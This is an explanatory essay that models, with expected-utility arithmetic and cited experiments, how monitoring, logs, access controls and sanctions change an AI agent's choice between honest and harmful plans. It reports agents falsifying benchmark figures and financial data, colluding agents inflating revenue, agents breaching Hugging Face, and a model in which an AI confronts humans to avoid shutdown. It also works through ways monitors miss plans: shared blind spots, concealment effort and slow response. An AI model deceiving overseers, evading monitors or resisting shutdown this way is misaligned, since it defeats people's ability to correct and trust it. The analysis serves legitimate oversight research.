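# How detection, monitoring and security barriers add to the cost of harmful AI plans

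## What makes a harmful plan cost more to carry out

AI systems can often reach a goal in more than one way, and some of the ways harm people. Developers therefore surround these systems with monitors, logs and limits on access. A harmful plan has to get past these barriers, which do little to hinder an honest plan for the same goal. A plan's execution cost is the effort, time and money an agent spends carrying it out, plus the risk of losing what the agent already has. The added cost is the part of a harmful plan's execution cost that an honest plan for the same goal would not have. AI safety researchers do not yet know whether the added cost is large enough to change what an AI system does.

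*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its books and tells it to increase the savings that the company reports for the year. The agent could find two software licences in the company's contracts and invoices that do the same job, cancel one and report the saving. This plan is benign because the agent's overseers would allow it if they understood it. The agent could also falsify the figures, which would be a harmful plan because it damages others and the overseers would stop it if they understood it. Choosing the harmful plan would show misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.

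Falsifying results sometimes takes less work than producing them honestly. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), which presents crowdsourced cases of agents misbehaving, describes an agent that had to compare three algorithms and get a high score from an automatic checker that rewarded wide gaps in performance. The agent changed one running time in its report from 0.7 to 5.21 seconds, left the other results accurate, and scored 100 out of 100.

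A false number in a company's accounts has to match other records. If an AI agent invents a saving of $40,000 on freight, it also has to fake a lower invoice from the carrier, a payment that matches the invoice, and an entry in some other account to cover the extra $40,000 that actually left the bank. An agent that negotiated a real discount doesn't have to fake matching records, because the transaction itself produces them.

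The claim under test is that barriers push a goal-directed system, one that chooses actions for their outcomes, towards benign plans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best non-rogue option, judged by the AI's own motivations. The claim rests on this comparison. On this view, barriers only have to make the falsified accounts a worse option for the AI than the cancelled licence, not impossible or even very hard.

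### Five sources of added cost

Live monitoring is the most direct way to make a harmful plan harder to carry out. A monitor is a person or program that reviews an AI system's actions or reasoning and can raise an alert or stop the system. Researchers call it trusted monitoring when the monitor is a weaker AI model that developers believe is safe. The reasoning reviewed is usually the chain of thought, which *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the intermediate steps a model produces while solving a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that both people and programs can review these steps. Under a live monitor, an agent falsifying accounts has to make each step look like ordinary bookkeeping, possibly including the steps of its own reasoning. It also risks being stopped halfway through, with some entries changed and the rest still contradicting them.

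Monitoring hinders a harmful plan more when it covers more of the agent's actions and responds faster. If the monitor checks one entry in a hundred at random and the agent needs to falsify three entries, all three escape review about 97% of the time. Carlsmith calls this problem oversight scarcity. He also describes oversight latency, where the reviewer would recognise every bad action but responds too slowly to prevent the damage.

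Logs that someone can read later keep an agent at risk long after it acts. An agent that evades the monitor in March can still lose everything in November, when an auditor reviews the transaction history. Human fraud gives an idea of how long this risk can last. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases that its members investigated, puts the median duration of a fraud at 12 months, and of financial statement fraud at 24. An agent can try to shorten its exposure by editing the log, which takes effort if it has write access and fails if it doesn't. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. The researchers kept the record of the agents' actions outside the container in which the agents ran, so nothing the agents did inside it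 could have changed that record.

Access controls are rules, enforced by software, on which systems, data and tools an agent can use. An agent can make real savings for a company with read access to contracts and payments and permission to cancel licences, but to fake savings it needs write access to the underlying records. If the company withholds write access to past entries, an honest agent can still do its work, while a dishonest one has to find a password, a software flaw or an employee willing to help. Each of these takes effort and may leave a trace.

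*Survive at All Costs* (2026) shows how little extra work a harmful plan can take where no such rule exists. The researchers had an agent prepare a company's annual financial reports for 2020 to 2024, put it under pressure to survive, and told it in a note that hardly anyone would monitor what it did with the raw data. In one run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent read the figures for 2020 and decided that they needed no adjustment. For 2024 it read the data file, used one extra command to tamper with it, and read it again.

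Sanctions are losses that overseers or courts impose after detection, such as shutdown, retraining, withdrawn permissions or a legal penalty. The agent gives up nothing at the start but risks losing what it has. For people, this risk is considerable. In the same survey of fraud cases, employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters, and 54% of the cases went to law enforcement, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). It is much less clear what an AI agent stands to lose, since a shutdown is a loss only to an agent whose goals or motivations give it a reason to keep running.

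A threat can also make the honest plan riskier instead of the harmful one. If the company announces that it will replace the agent for missing the savings target, an honest agent risks being replaced in a year when there are few savings to find. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes this effect in a money-laundering scenario. Some agents reported high rates of suspicious activity when the prompt only offered an incentive for a low rate, but manipulated the compliance report when a low rate was the condition for keeping a contract. Data on human fraud are consistent with this. Among the behavioural warning signs that ACFE tracks, excessive pressure from within the organisation is associated with the highest median loss, $532,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases.

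The remaining source of extra work is the cover story, the false account of its actions that an agent must keep consistent with its earlier statements and with the records. Most human fraudsters in the cases ACFE collected had put work into one, and only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. The fraudsters had created false physical documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%, and some had forced account reconciliations or booked fictitious journal entries. The survey covers only frauds that were caught, so it cannot show how much concealment was needed for frauds that went undetected.

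A first denial takes a language model little effort. In *Survive at All Costs*, the agent was asked whether it had ever secretly modified the data, and it said in one sentence that it had not. Follow-up questions make the lie harder to maintain, because each answer adds a statement that later answers and the ledger have to match. The agent in the algorithm comparison limited what it had to keep consistent by lying about only one number.

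### Effort, risk and delay

These five sources burden an agent with extra effort, risk of loss and delay. The agent spends the effort whether or not it is caught. Effort includes working time, computing power and money. For a language model, it also includes reasoning tokens, the units of text the model produces while working out an answer, which researchers use as a measure of effort. The agent loses nothing from the risk unless it is detected, but the loss may then be large. The expected loss is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. Delay matters when the goal has a deadline, and it also gives reviewers more time to look for the plan.

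An agent can trade effort, time and the risk of detection against one another. Ten more hours of work on a forged invoice may lower the chance that an auditor rejects it, and so may waiting until the end of the quarter, when the clerks are busy. Effort alone is therefore a poor measure of added cost, because an agent that cheats quickly and carelessly takes a large risk with little effort.

Barriers add to the cost of honest work too, so a high cost for the harmful plan doesn't by itself determine which plan a system will prefer. Let *H* be the execution cost of the falsified accounts and *B* that of the real savings. If a barrier raises *H* by *h* and *B* by *b*, the difference *H* − *B* changes by *h* − *b*, and only that change can affect the choice of a system that compares the two plans. Suppose, for illustration, that finding real savings takes 30 hours and falsifying them takes 4,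 because the falsifier skips the search. The company then requires a manager's approval for every ledger entry, which adds 5 hours to either plan. The totals are now 35 and 9, so falsification is still 26 hours quicker. Suppose the company instead has the bank send its statements directly to an auditor, who checks each claimed saving against them. This adds an hour of work on references for the honest agent and 40 hours for the falsifier, if it can pass the check at all. The totals become 31 hours for real savings and 44 for falsified ones.

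The same delay can hurt a harmful plan more than an honest one. A two-day hold on payments makes an honest plan finish two days late, but it may ruin a harmful plan that depended on finishing before a slow reviewer responded.

A barrier can also reduce the difference in effort between the harmful plan and the honest one. If the agent must wait weeks for permission to read the contracts, the honest plan takes more effort than the harmful one. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies criminology to the agent incidents of 2026. In all three groups of incidents it examines in depth, an agent had a goal, found the approved route blocked, and substituted its own. Security that obstructs legitimate work can thus make the harmful plan more attractive, and measuring only the harmful plan would not reveal this effect.

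### Deterring an agent and blocking it

Everything so far assumes an agent that weighs costs. Deterrence, the prevention of an act by the prospect of a sanction, depends on that assumption, but blocking an act does not. If the software does not allow changes to past entries, an agent cannot change them, whether it calculates carefully, miscalculates, or never considers the matter. Carlsmith compares oversight to the guards in a prison and static protections to the bars. Oversight can both block and deter, since a monitor can halt a payment and knowledge of the monitor may deter the next attempt. Carlsmith puts his hopes in restricting what an AI can do and in rewarding cooperation, and is wary of deterrence by punishment for both moral and practical reasons.

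The two are easy to confuse in experiments. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from the companies Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, includes a case close to the savings example. AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. In one experiment, the researchers told the agents in charge of two rival roasting companies to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. No model had reached that target without such pressure. In all three runs where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both companies, they sold each other the same quantity of coffee at about 60 times the market price, and each booked the sale as revenue.

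The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt warning that an external auditor would review every transaction and report any trade that was not at a market price. The inflated trades stopped in all three runs. The agents sold real coffee below cost instead, and average revenue at the company under study fell from $34,514 to $17,252, short of the target. A different sentence, which called such trades fraud and forbade them without mentioning an auditor, also stopped them, with revenue of $17,394. The agents may have weighed the risk of an audit, or they may have taken the warning as a hint about what the company wanted and complied. Three runs per condition cannot show which, and because the plain prohibition had the same effect, the change cannot be confidently attributed to deterrence.

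*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* offers similar evidence. One sentence stating the norm ended the cheating in every model, with or without pressure. A third of the agents that cheated had considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught, so the possibility of detection was not enough to stop them.

*CoffeeBench* also contains something like a block, because an inflated trade needs a partner. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second company, it declined such trades despite facing the same target, so none took place, regardless of what GPT-6 Astra had calculated.

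A change to the accounting rules reduced the reward instead. The researchers set a target for net income rather than revenue, then compared books that kept overpriced stock at its purchase price with books that wrote it down at the end of the period, which removed most of the gain from inflated trades. Across four choices of partner, the write-down cut the number of runs with inflated trades from six in twelve to one in twelve. The two GPT-6 Astra agents then turned to the market price that the write-down relied on. They stopped selling their best coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule would accept. Criminologists call such a shift to another route, target or form displacement, and Lemieux and Abouzeid describe it as the standard corollary of prevention that works by closing off opportunities. Blocking one route therefore adds the effort of finding and using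 another, which may deter an agent that weighs that effort but won't deter one that doesn't.

In an AI control evaluation, people, or an AI acting on their instructions, try to defeat a set of safeguards to find out whether it would hold against a misaligned system. Carlsmith, who calls this stress-testing, asks for attackers about as capable as the AI in question and for conditions close to the real ones. These evaluations don't show whether an agent would attack without being told to. Testing that requires experiments like the coffee trade, where nobody told the agents to cheat.

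The main doubt is whether barriers add much to the cost of a harmful plan when the AI is very capable. In his earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith notes that classic arguments about AI risk assume a system that could take over the world very easily, by many paths. For such a system, the added cost would be close to nothing. Without that assumption, he argues, the trade-offs become substantially more complex. In his later essay, he identifies the central difficulty as superhuman strategies, which are plans that people could not have thought of in advance or could not recognise as harmful while an AI carried them out. He still expects barriers to matter somewhat for very capable systems, and a good deal more for the weaker ones that come earlier.

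The savings example suggests that these costs may not all fall together as AI models improve. Writing forty invoices that agree with one another is mostly producing text, which a better language model does faster and with fewer mistakes. But better invoices can't change a statement that the bank sends straight to the auditor. To get around that check, the agent would have to break into the bank's or the auditor's systems, or win over someone who works at either, and the added cost would depend on how good it is at those things.

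## How the chance of detection changes the value of a plan

Economists compare a risky illegal plan with a safe legal one using a method that goes back to Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources in other ways. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of that number over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Offenders in this model can have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

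Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence like this:

*EU* = *p* *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) *U*(*Y*)

Here *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the income from the offence (including non-monetary satisfaction), *f* is the monetary equivalent of the punishment, and *U* converts money into utility. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. Becker put the other influences, including a person's willingness to break the law, into a single catch-all variable, which would also include an AI system's values. A system that dislikes deceiving people gains less from a deceptive plan and might reject it whatever the chance of being caught.

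### A threshold for an AI agent

Becker's equation needs two changes to fit an agent choosing between falsifying accounts and making real savings. The first is to add the value of the honest alternative, as *Crime and Economic Incentives* (Draca and Machin, 2015) does for people by including the legal wage. The second is to subtract the gain if the agent is caught. In Becker's equation, a convicted offender keeps the income *Y* and pays the penalty *f* out of it, but a company that discovers a false saving will usually correct its books, so the agent loses the gain as well. *Economics of Criminal Behavior* (Eide, 1997) sets out a version with this second change and credits it to the economists Brown and Reynolds.

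Let *P* be the probability that the harmful plan succeeds undetected, *G* the gain from success, *L* the loss if overseers catch the agent, and *B* the value of the benign plan. (*B* is now a value and no longer a cost.) All the amounts are in units of whatever the agent cares about. To keep things simple, the benign plan always works, and the harmful plan fails only through detection. The harmful plan then wins only if

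*PG* − (1 − *P*)*L* > *B*

which rearranges to

*P* > (*B* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose that falsifying the accounts is worth 100 to the agent if it succeeds and −100 if it is detected, and that the honest plan is worth 60. Falsifying the accounts is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 160/200, or 0.8, even though success is worth 40 more than honest work.

Most harmful plans take several steps, and each step gives overseers another chance to notice. If every step carries an independent 2% chance of detection, a plan with *n* steps succeeds with probability *P* = 0.98ⁿ. With eleven steps, *P* is 0.801 and the harmful plan is worth 60.1, slightly more than the honest one. With twelve, *P* is 0.785 and the harmful plan is worth 56.9, so the honest plan is worth more from the twelfth step on. An agent that needs a false invoice, a matching payment and a balancing entry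 for each invented saving reaches twelve steps with its fourth saving.

The table shows how far this result moves when one number changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Threshold for *P* | Benign plan wins from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | step 12 |
| Detection chance per step doubles to 4% | 0.80 | step 6 |
| Loss doubles to 200 | 0.87 | step 8 |
| Benign plan is worth 80 | 0.90 | step 6 |
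| Agent has nothing to lose (*L* = 0) | 0.60 | step 26 |
| Gain rises to 1,000 | 0.15 | step 96 |

Doubling the chance of detection reduces a plan's value more than doubling the loss does. An agent that is caught forfeits both *G* and *L*, so a higher chance of detection puts both at greater risk, while a harsher penalty raises only *L*. In Becker's equation, the offender keeps the gain even when caught, so equal percentage increases in *p* and *f* have the same effect on anyone who is indifferent to risk. Judges commonly held that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker showed that in his model this would mean that offenders like risk. As Eide notes, that conclusion doesn't follow in Brown and Reynolds's version of the model.

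Research on people fits the first four rows fairly well. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economic literature and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legitimate jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, reached a similar view about the certainty and severity of punishment, and tentatively suggested moving money from long sentences to policing. For an AI agent, *L* is the least certain of the four numbers, because the agent may not count a shutdown as a loss.

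The last row is worrying because an agent that wants something far more than anything it could get through honest work will accept a low chance of success, so a 2% risk of detection per step hardly deters it.

The effort of hiding a plan also lowers its value. If concealment takes effort worth *c*, whether or not it works, the threshold becomes (*B* + *L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*). With *c* at 20 the threshold is 0.9, and with *c* at 40 it reaches 1, so no chance of success is good enough. But the agent decides how much hiding to do. Suppose it can halve the risk at each of the twelve steps to 1% for an effort worth 10. *P* then rises from 0.785 to 0.886, and the plan is worth 67.3 after subtracting the effort, which is again more than the honest plan. Because the agent can choose the combination of effort and risk that lowers the plan's value least, overseers who assume perfect concealment may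 overestimate the reduction.

### Real and perceived risk

Becker didn't think that offenders need perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation for his model to apply to them. Training might produce the same pattern in an AI system even if the system never makes this comparison. If a training process rewards cheating that goes unnoticed and penalises cheating that a checker catches, a model can learn to cheat where cheating earns more reward on average. OpenAI found a hint of this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), some models had received rewards in training after using unintended methods, which OpenAI says can reinforce the behaviour.

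If training works like this, more frequent checks during training should reduce cheating. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests economic hypotheses like this one on language models and reports in its subtitle that frequent audits curb the rent, the reward a model collects without earning it. The main experiments used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the rest used models with at most 8 billion, and all of them ran in a computational sandbox. Frontier systems are far larger, so the result is at best suggestive for them.

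Experiments on larger agents have had mixed results. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested a cue of guardianship, criminologists' term for the presence of someone or something able to prevent an offence. The cue cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, the models that had most often given deterrence as their reason for refusing to cheat in the paper's first study. A model's answers about hypothetical cheating are therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to the risk of being caught. Models like DeepSeek and Qwen may need a barrier that blocks the act.

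An agent that weighs the risk of detection has to rely on its own estimate of that risk. For this reason, Eide defines the probability in Becker's equation as subjective. In a review of research on perceived risk, NSI (2024) reports that the actual and perceived chances of punishment often differ widely, and that the perceived chance influences people's behavior more.

In the worked example, an agent that believes the risk of detection is 1% per step, when it is really 2%, will prefer the harmful plan if it takes 22 steps or fewer. A 20-step plan would really succeed only two times in three and be worth about 33 on average, much less than the 60 from the honest plan. Choosing the harmful plan is a mistake by the agent's own standards, but it may already have harmed other people by the time overseers catch it. The opposite error helps the overseers, because a weak monitor deters an agent that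 believes the monitor is strong, at least until the agent tries something and gets away with it.

### When extra steps add no risk

The result that the benign plan is better from the twelfth step onward assumes that each step gives the monitor an independent chance of detecting the harmful plan. Real monitors may not work that way. For example, a monitor that checks whether every invoice has a matching payment will pass the first false invoice that has one, and it will pass the next thirty-nine for the same reason.

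In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of plan at all. If it can, it catches the agent; otherwise, the agent can take any number of steps without being caught. *P* therefore stays at 0.98 for a plan of any length, and the harmful plan is worth 98 − 2 = 96, compared with 60 for the honest one.

Most monitors probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Let *q* be the chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of plan, and *r* the chance that it then catches any given step. The probability of success is

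*P* = (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)^*n*

The second term shrinks as the plan gets longer, but the first doesn't, so *P* never falls below 1 − *q*. If *q* is 25% and *r* is 8%, the first step still carries a 2% risk of detection, but the benign plan is worth more only when the harmful plan has at least twenty steps. If *q* is 20% and *r* is 10%, the first-step risk is the same, but the benign plan is never worth more, because *P* approaches 0.8 without dropping below it. A developer who tested the monitor only on single steps would measure the same 2% risk in all these cases.

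The company can fix this by adding a different monitor, since a second copy of the same one would have the same blind spot. Suppose the second monitor also has *q* at 20% and *r* at 10%, but its blind spots are unrelated to the first one's. The chance that both are blind to the plan is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is well below the threshold. The benign plan then has the higher value from the eighth step on.

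Choosing records at random makes the selection independent, so an auditor is more likely to look at a false entry when there are more of them. But the auditor still has to know what to look for. A mistake at Anthropic illustrates this, although nobody was hiding anything. The company accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought to the scoring process in 8% of its training environments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that an audit of 100 random samples of what the scoring process received would probably have caught the fault. If the samples were spread evenly over the environments, the chance of drawing at least one faulty case would be above 99.9%. The argument assumes that someone had clearly told the auditor what problem to look for.

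### When detection comes too late

So far we have assumed that detection always cancels the gain from a plan. This is true of false savings, because the company can restate its accounts. But when success can't be reversed, as when an agent has published data, detection can still impose the loss from being caught but can't cancel the gain.

Suppose the agent reaches its goal at the sixth of twelve steps and spends the other six hiding what it did, still at a 2% risk each. If overseers catch it in the first half, it loses 100. If they catch it in the second half, it also loses 100 but keeps the 100 it gained, so it breaks even. The expected value of the plan is about 67, compared with 57 when detection at any step cancels the gain. The harmful plan beats the honest one again, although the total chance of detection is the same. If success also puts the agent beyond punishment, for instance because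 nobody can shut it down, the value rises to about 77.

Becker's original equation is the limiting case in which an offender keeps the gain even when caught. With the same numbers, the harmful plan would then need only a 60% chance of going undetected, and the benign plan would be the better choice from the twenty-sixth step instead of the twelfth.

A monitor's response speed can matter as much as its accuracy. AiNews reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents assigns each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its completion, and that OpenAI's long-term aim is to check actions before they run. A half-hour delay leaves time to undo most changes to financial accounts, but it is too long for an act that becomes irreversible within seconds. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that safeguards have to operate as fast as the agents do.

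Delay can also make the loss seem smaller. Eide points out that the gains from crime often come immediately and the punishment later, so people who care less about the future have more reason to offend. If the agent in the example counts a delayed loss at half its size, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.73, and the benign plan is better only from the sixteenth step.

AI agents' discount rates are hard to determine. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, every model discounted future rewards more steeply when the researchers put it under pressure, but most of the effect came from the conversation itself. The researchers concluded that a model tends to treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Asking a model twice may therefore change the measured discount rate.

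### Why an alert is not a detection

A monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful actions on which it raises an alert. Detection also requires someone to read the alert, understand it and act on it, so the catch rate alone does not give the chance of detection.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. The monitor raises an alert on 80% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 8 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. If the staff can review only 200 alerts and choose them at random, they see about a fifth of the real ones, and the chance of detecting a harmful action falls from 80% to about 16%.

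The chance of detection can reverse an agent's choice between a harmful plan and an honest one. In this example, the honest plan is worth 60 and the harmful plan consists of a single action. If the chance of detection is 80%, the harmful plan has an expected value of −60, and any agent that weighs the outcomes would choose the honest plan. If the chance is 16%, the harmful plan is worth about 68, so the agent would choose it instead.

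Improving the catch rate barely helps here. A monitor that flagged all ten harmful actions, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise effective detection from 16% to just under 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.02% would instead raise it to about 77%, since the staff could then read nearly every alert. In practice, though, a monitor set to raise fewer false alarms usually misses more harmful actions.

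Ranking the alerts is another way to use the same staff better. If most of the real ones are among the 200 that look most serious, effective detection rises back towards 80%. OpenAI's system assigns severity levels for this purpose, and AiNews describes its design as an attempt to limit human review while surfacing real problems quickly. The system had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs in about five months. But ranking works only if the monitor rates seriousness accurately, and a well-hidden plan is likely to look minor.

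The company could also hire enough people to read all 1,008 alerts, which would take about five times the staff. Becker included this kind of expense in his model. Police and courts cost money, so he asked how much enforcement was worth paying for instead of assuming that society should catch every offender.

People may review an alert and still not stop the plan. Axios reports that on 27 June 2026 a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board a month earlier. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July, and OpenAI later wrote that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The alert did not lower the agents' chance of success, because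 nobody stopped the run. If reviewers in the example above misjudged half the real alerts they read, the 16% would become 8%.

False alarms also hurt honest agents. Becker later added that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people, and the formula shows why overseers of AI should too. Suppose an honest agent has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused, in which case it loses its 60 and also the 100 that a guilty agent would lose. The benign plan is then worth only 44, so the threshold falls to 0.72 and the benign plan is the better choice from the seventeenth step instead of the twelfth. A company that shuts agents down because of unreviewed alerts may therefore weaken their incentive to choose the benign plan.

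### Harm that needs no hiding

Monitoring barely changes the value of some harmful plans because they have almost no added cost. The agent takes the same steps as in an honest plan, or steps that nobody has a reason to question.

In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, johnswentworth (2022) argues that a powerful AI might kill people as a side effect of some large project without ever thinking about the harm, much as people have driven plants to extinction by building where they grew. An overseer reading the AI's thoughts would find no plan to hurt anyone, and to raise the alarm would have to predict the consequences of a very complicated plan without the AI's help.

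*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends research into monitoring a model's reasoning for the intent to misbehave, and acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. If a model has no such intent, there is nothing for the monitor to find and the model has no cover story to maintain.

Two AI safety researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah, disputed the argument in the comments under the post. Shlegeris replied that people will be looking for signs that an AI is gaining power. If they don't notice any, it is most likely because the AI is working to hide them, which requires it to think about people. He added that people could also ask the AI whether they would be happy with the results of its plan. Shah objected that while an AI runs on computers that people can switch off, it has to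 reject easy plans that would reveal its aims, such as openly asking for more resources, and choose harder ones. He argued that something in the AI or its training must have ruled out the easy plans because of how people would react, and that overseers might be able to spot this.

johnswentworth answered that people avoid most punishable acts without ever considering them. An AI could likewise leave out everything that its overseers would notice and punish, and still have many plans left that would do harm they wouldn't notice. The disagreement comes down to how much serious harm lies in that second group. Shah's argument is convincing for an agent that needs something its overseers are watching, such as money or computing power. It has less force for damage that nobody measures, where the easy plan and the harmful plan are the same one.

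Harm within granted permissions is more ordinary. Suppose the agent that is allowed to cancel software licences cancels the company's backup software, knowing that nobody will miss it until a server fails, and reports the saving. Access controls don't make this plan any harder, because the agent uses only permissions it has. An auditor who checks the reported saving against the invoices and the bank statement will find that it is real. The agent's report omits only what the software was for. The simulated coffee companies did something similar when they sold to each other at the highest price the accounting rule allowed.

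Sometimes the person who orders the harm also controls the logs. If a finance director tells the agent to falsify the accounts and also decides who reviews its work, that review poses little risk to the agent. The board or an outside auditor would stop the plan if they understood it, but they see only what the director passes on. Refusing may even be riskier for the agent than complying. Suppose the director would replace an agent that refused, at a loss of 100. The value of the honest plan, *B*, is then −100, and with *L* at 100 the threshold is zero. An agent that cared only about these payoffs would falsify the accounts at any chance of success above zero.

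Outcome checks, which measure the state of the world after the agent has acted, can catch some of these harms without anyone having to read the agent's reasoning or recognise its steps. If someone tries to restore a file from backup every month, they will discover the missing software whatever the agent intended. The bank statements that go straight to the auditor work even against a finance director, as long as the director has no power over the auditor. An agent that expects such checks also has a reason to look for side effects that it would otherwise ignore.

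But someone has to think of the right measurement in advance, which was the difficulty johnswentworth raised. The harm also has to show up while there is still time to act, so a monthly restore test doesn't help if the server fails in the second week.

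## Whether legal sanctions and shutdown can deter an AI

Detection matters to an agent only if overseers then take away something it values. In the worked examples so far, overseers always do this, and the agent counts the loss at 100. Either assumption can be wrong, because punishing an AI may do people more harm than the AI did, and the AI may have nothing it would mind losing.

### A game of trade and theft

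*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models whether humans would find it worthwhile to punish an AI for theft. The AI is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that humans own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, the humans either do nothing or pay to take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as a fine, a cap on electricity or computing power, or the loss of internet access. In this version of the game, the AI is strong enough to steal but can't escape the sanction.

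The AI likes unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft. Humans like trade best. Thompson's result depends only on these rankings and a comparison of two human losses, but the illustrative numbers below make it easier to follow.

| Outcome | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 60 | 50 |
| AI steals, humans do nothing | 100 | −80 |
| AI steals, humans punish | −100 | −30 |

We can solve the game by starting from the last move. After a theft, humans lose 80 if they do nothing and 30 if they punish, so they punish. The AI can work this out in advance, so it compares 60 from trade with −100 from a punished theft, and it trades. The threat deters even an AI that is indifferent to people, because it changes the AI's own payoffs. But if humans instead lost 90 by punishing, they would not punish, and the AI would steal.

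Thompson argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to save resources, since it can then put more towards the goal. With a credible sanction in place, he argues, trading for a material such as zinc uses fewer resources than any other way of getting it. He extends the argument to fraud, blackmail and pollution.

The humans in this game always notice the theft. If they might miss it, the AI in the table trades only when the chance of punishment is above 20%, which is the complement of the 0.8 threshold for the falsified accounts. The game also has only one round, so it hides a weakness that appears when thefts are repeated. If people lose 30 by punishing a theft and 20 by ignoring it, they will ignore it, and an AI that steals this much fifty times will have taken 1,000 from them. Punishing the first theft would leave them better off if it prevented the others, but someone has to accept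 the immediate loss. Thompson accepts that people may tolerate some harm from AI when enforcement costs too much.

The more a company relies on an AI agent, the more it disrupts its own work if it punishes the agent by shutting it down. If the agent runs the payroll, nobody gets paid until someone else takes over. The company's threat to shut down the agent therefore becomes less believable as it gives the agent more work.

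### When people cannot punish

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to sanction, and looks for other things that might restrain it, one of which is competition. If several such AIs control different territories, people can move away from one that takes too much. Suppose that stealing everything brings an AI 100 now but only 20 in each later period, because people leave and take their productive capacity with them, while taking a moderate share brings 60 in every period. The AI then takes the moderate share if its discount factor, the value it places now on one unit of next period's income, is at least 0.5.

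The same inequality applies when a single AI rules and nobody can leave. People who have lost everything produce little, so a patient AI taxes them instead of plundering them. Thompson compares such an AI to a rational autocrat and admits that the same reasoning also applies to slavery.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It will pay if it is patient enough to prefer getting zinc later to ignoring humans altogether. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

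All three alternatives to punishment assume that people produce something the AI cannot get more easily without them. Thompson defends this with comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others. An AI might do better to design machines and let people mine zinc. But the principle doesn't explain why the AI would leave people the mines, the farmland and the electricity. If machines could produce 70 per period from the same resources, the AI in the example would take those resources and lose nothing when people stopped working. The model of payment in advance also gives the AI no way to force people to produce. Thompson's results are therefore more convincing for an AI that still depends on human work, and people have a better chance of punishing that AI anyway.

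### How shutdown can provoke an AI

The prospect of shutdown can also give an AI a reason to fight. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI gains by permanently removing people's power to switch it off, which he calls confrontation. The AI earns a reward *r* in every time step while it runs and has a discount factor *γ* per step. In each step, humans shut it down with probability *p*. Confrontation costs the AI a one-off amount *C* and its reward for that step. It always succeeds, and it ends the risk of shutdown for good. The two plans are worth

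Obeying: *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

Confronting: −*C* + *γr* / (1 − *γ*)

In Saklakov's main example, *r* is 1, *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1%. Obeying is then worth 50.25 and confronting humans is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI confronts them if the cost *C* is less than 48.75, or about 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov concludes that without strong alignment or institutional measures, a capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans by default.

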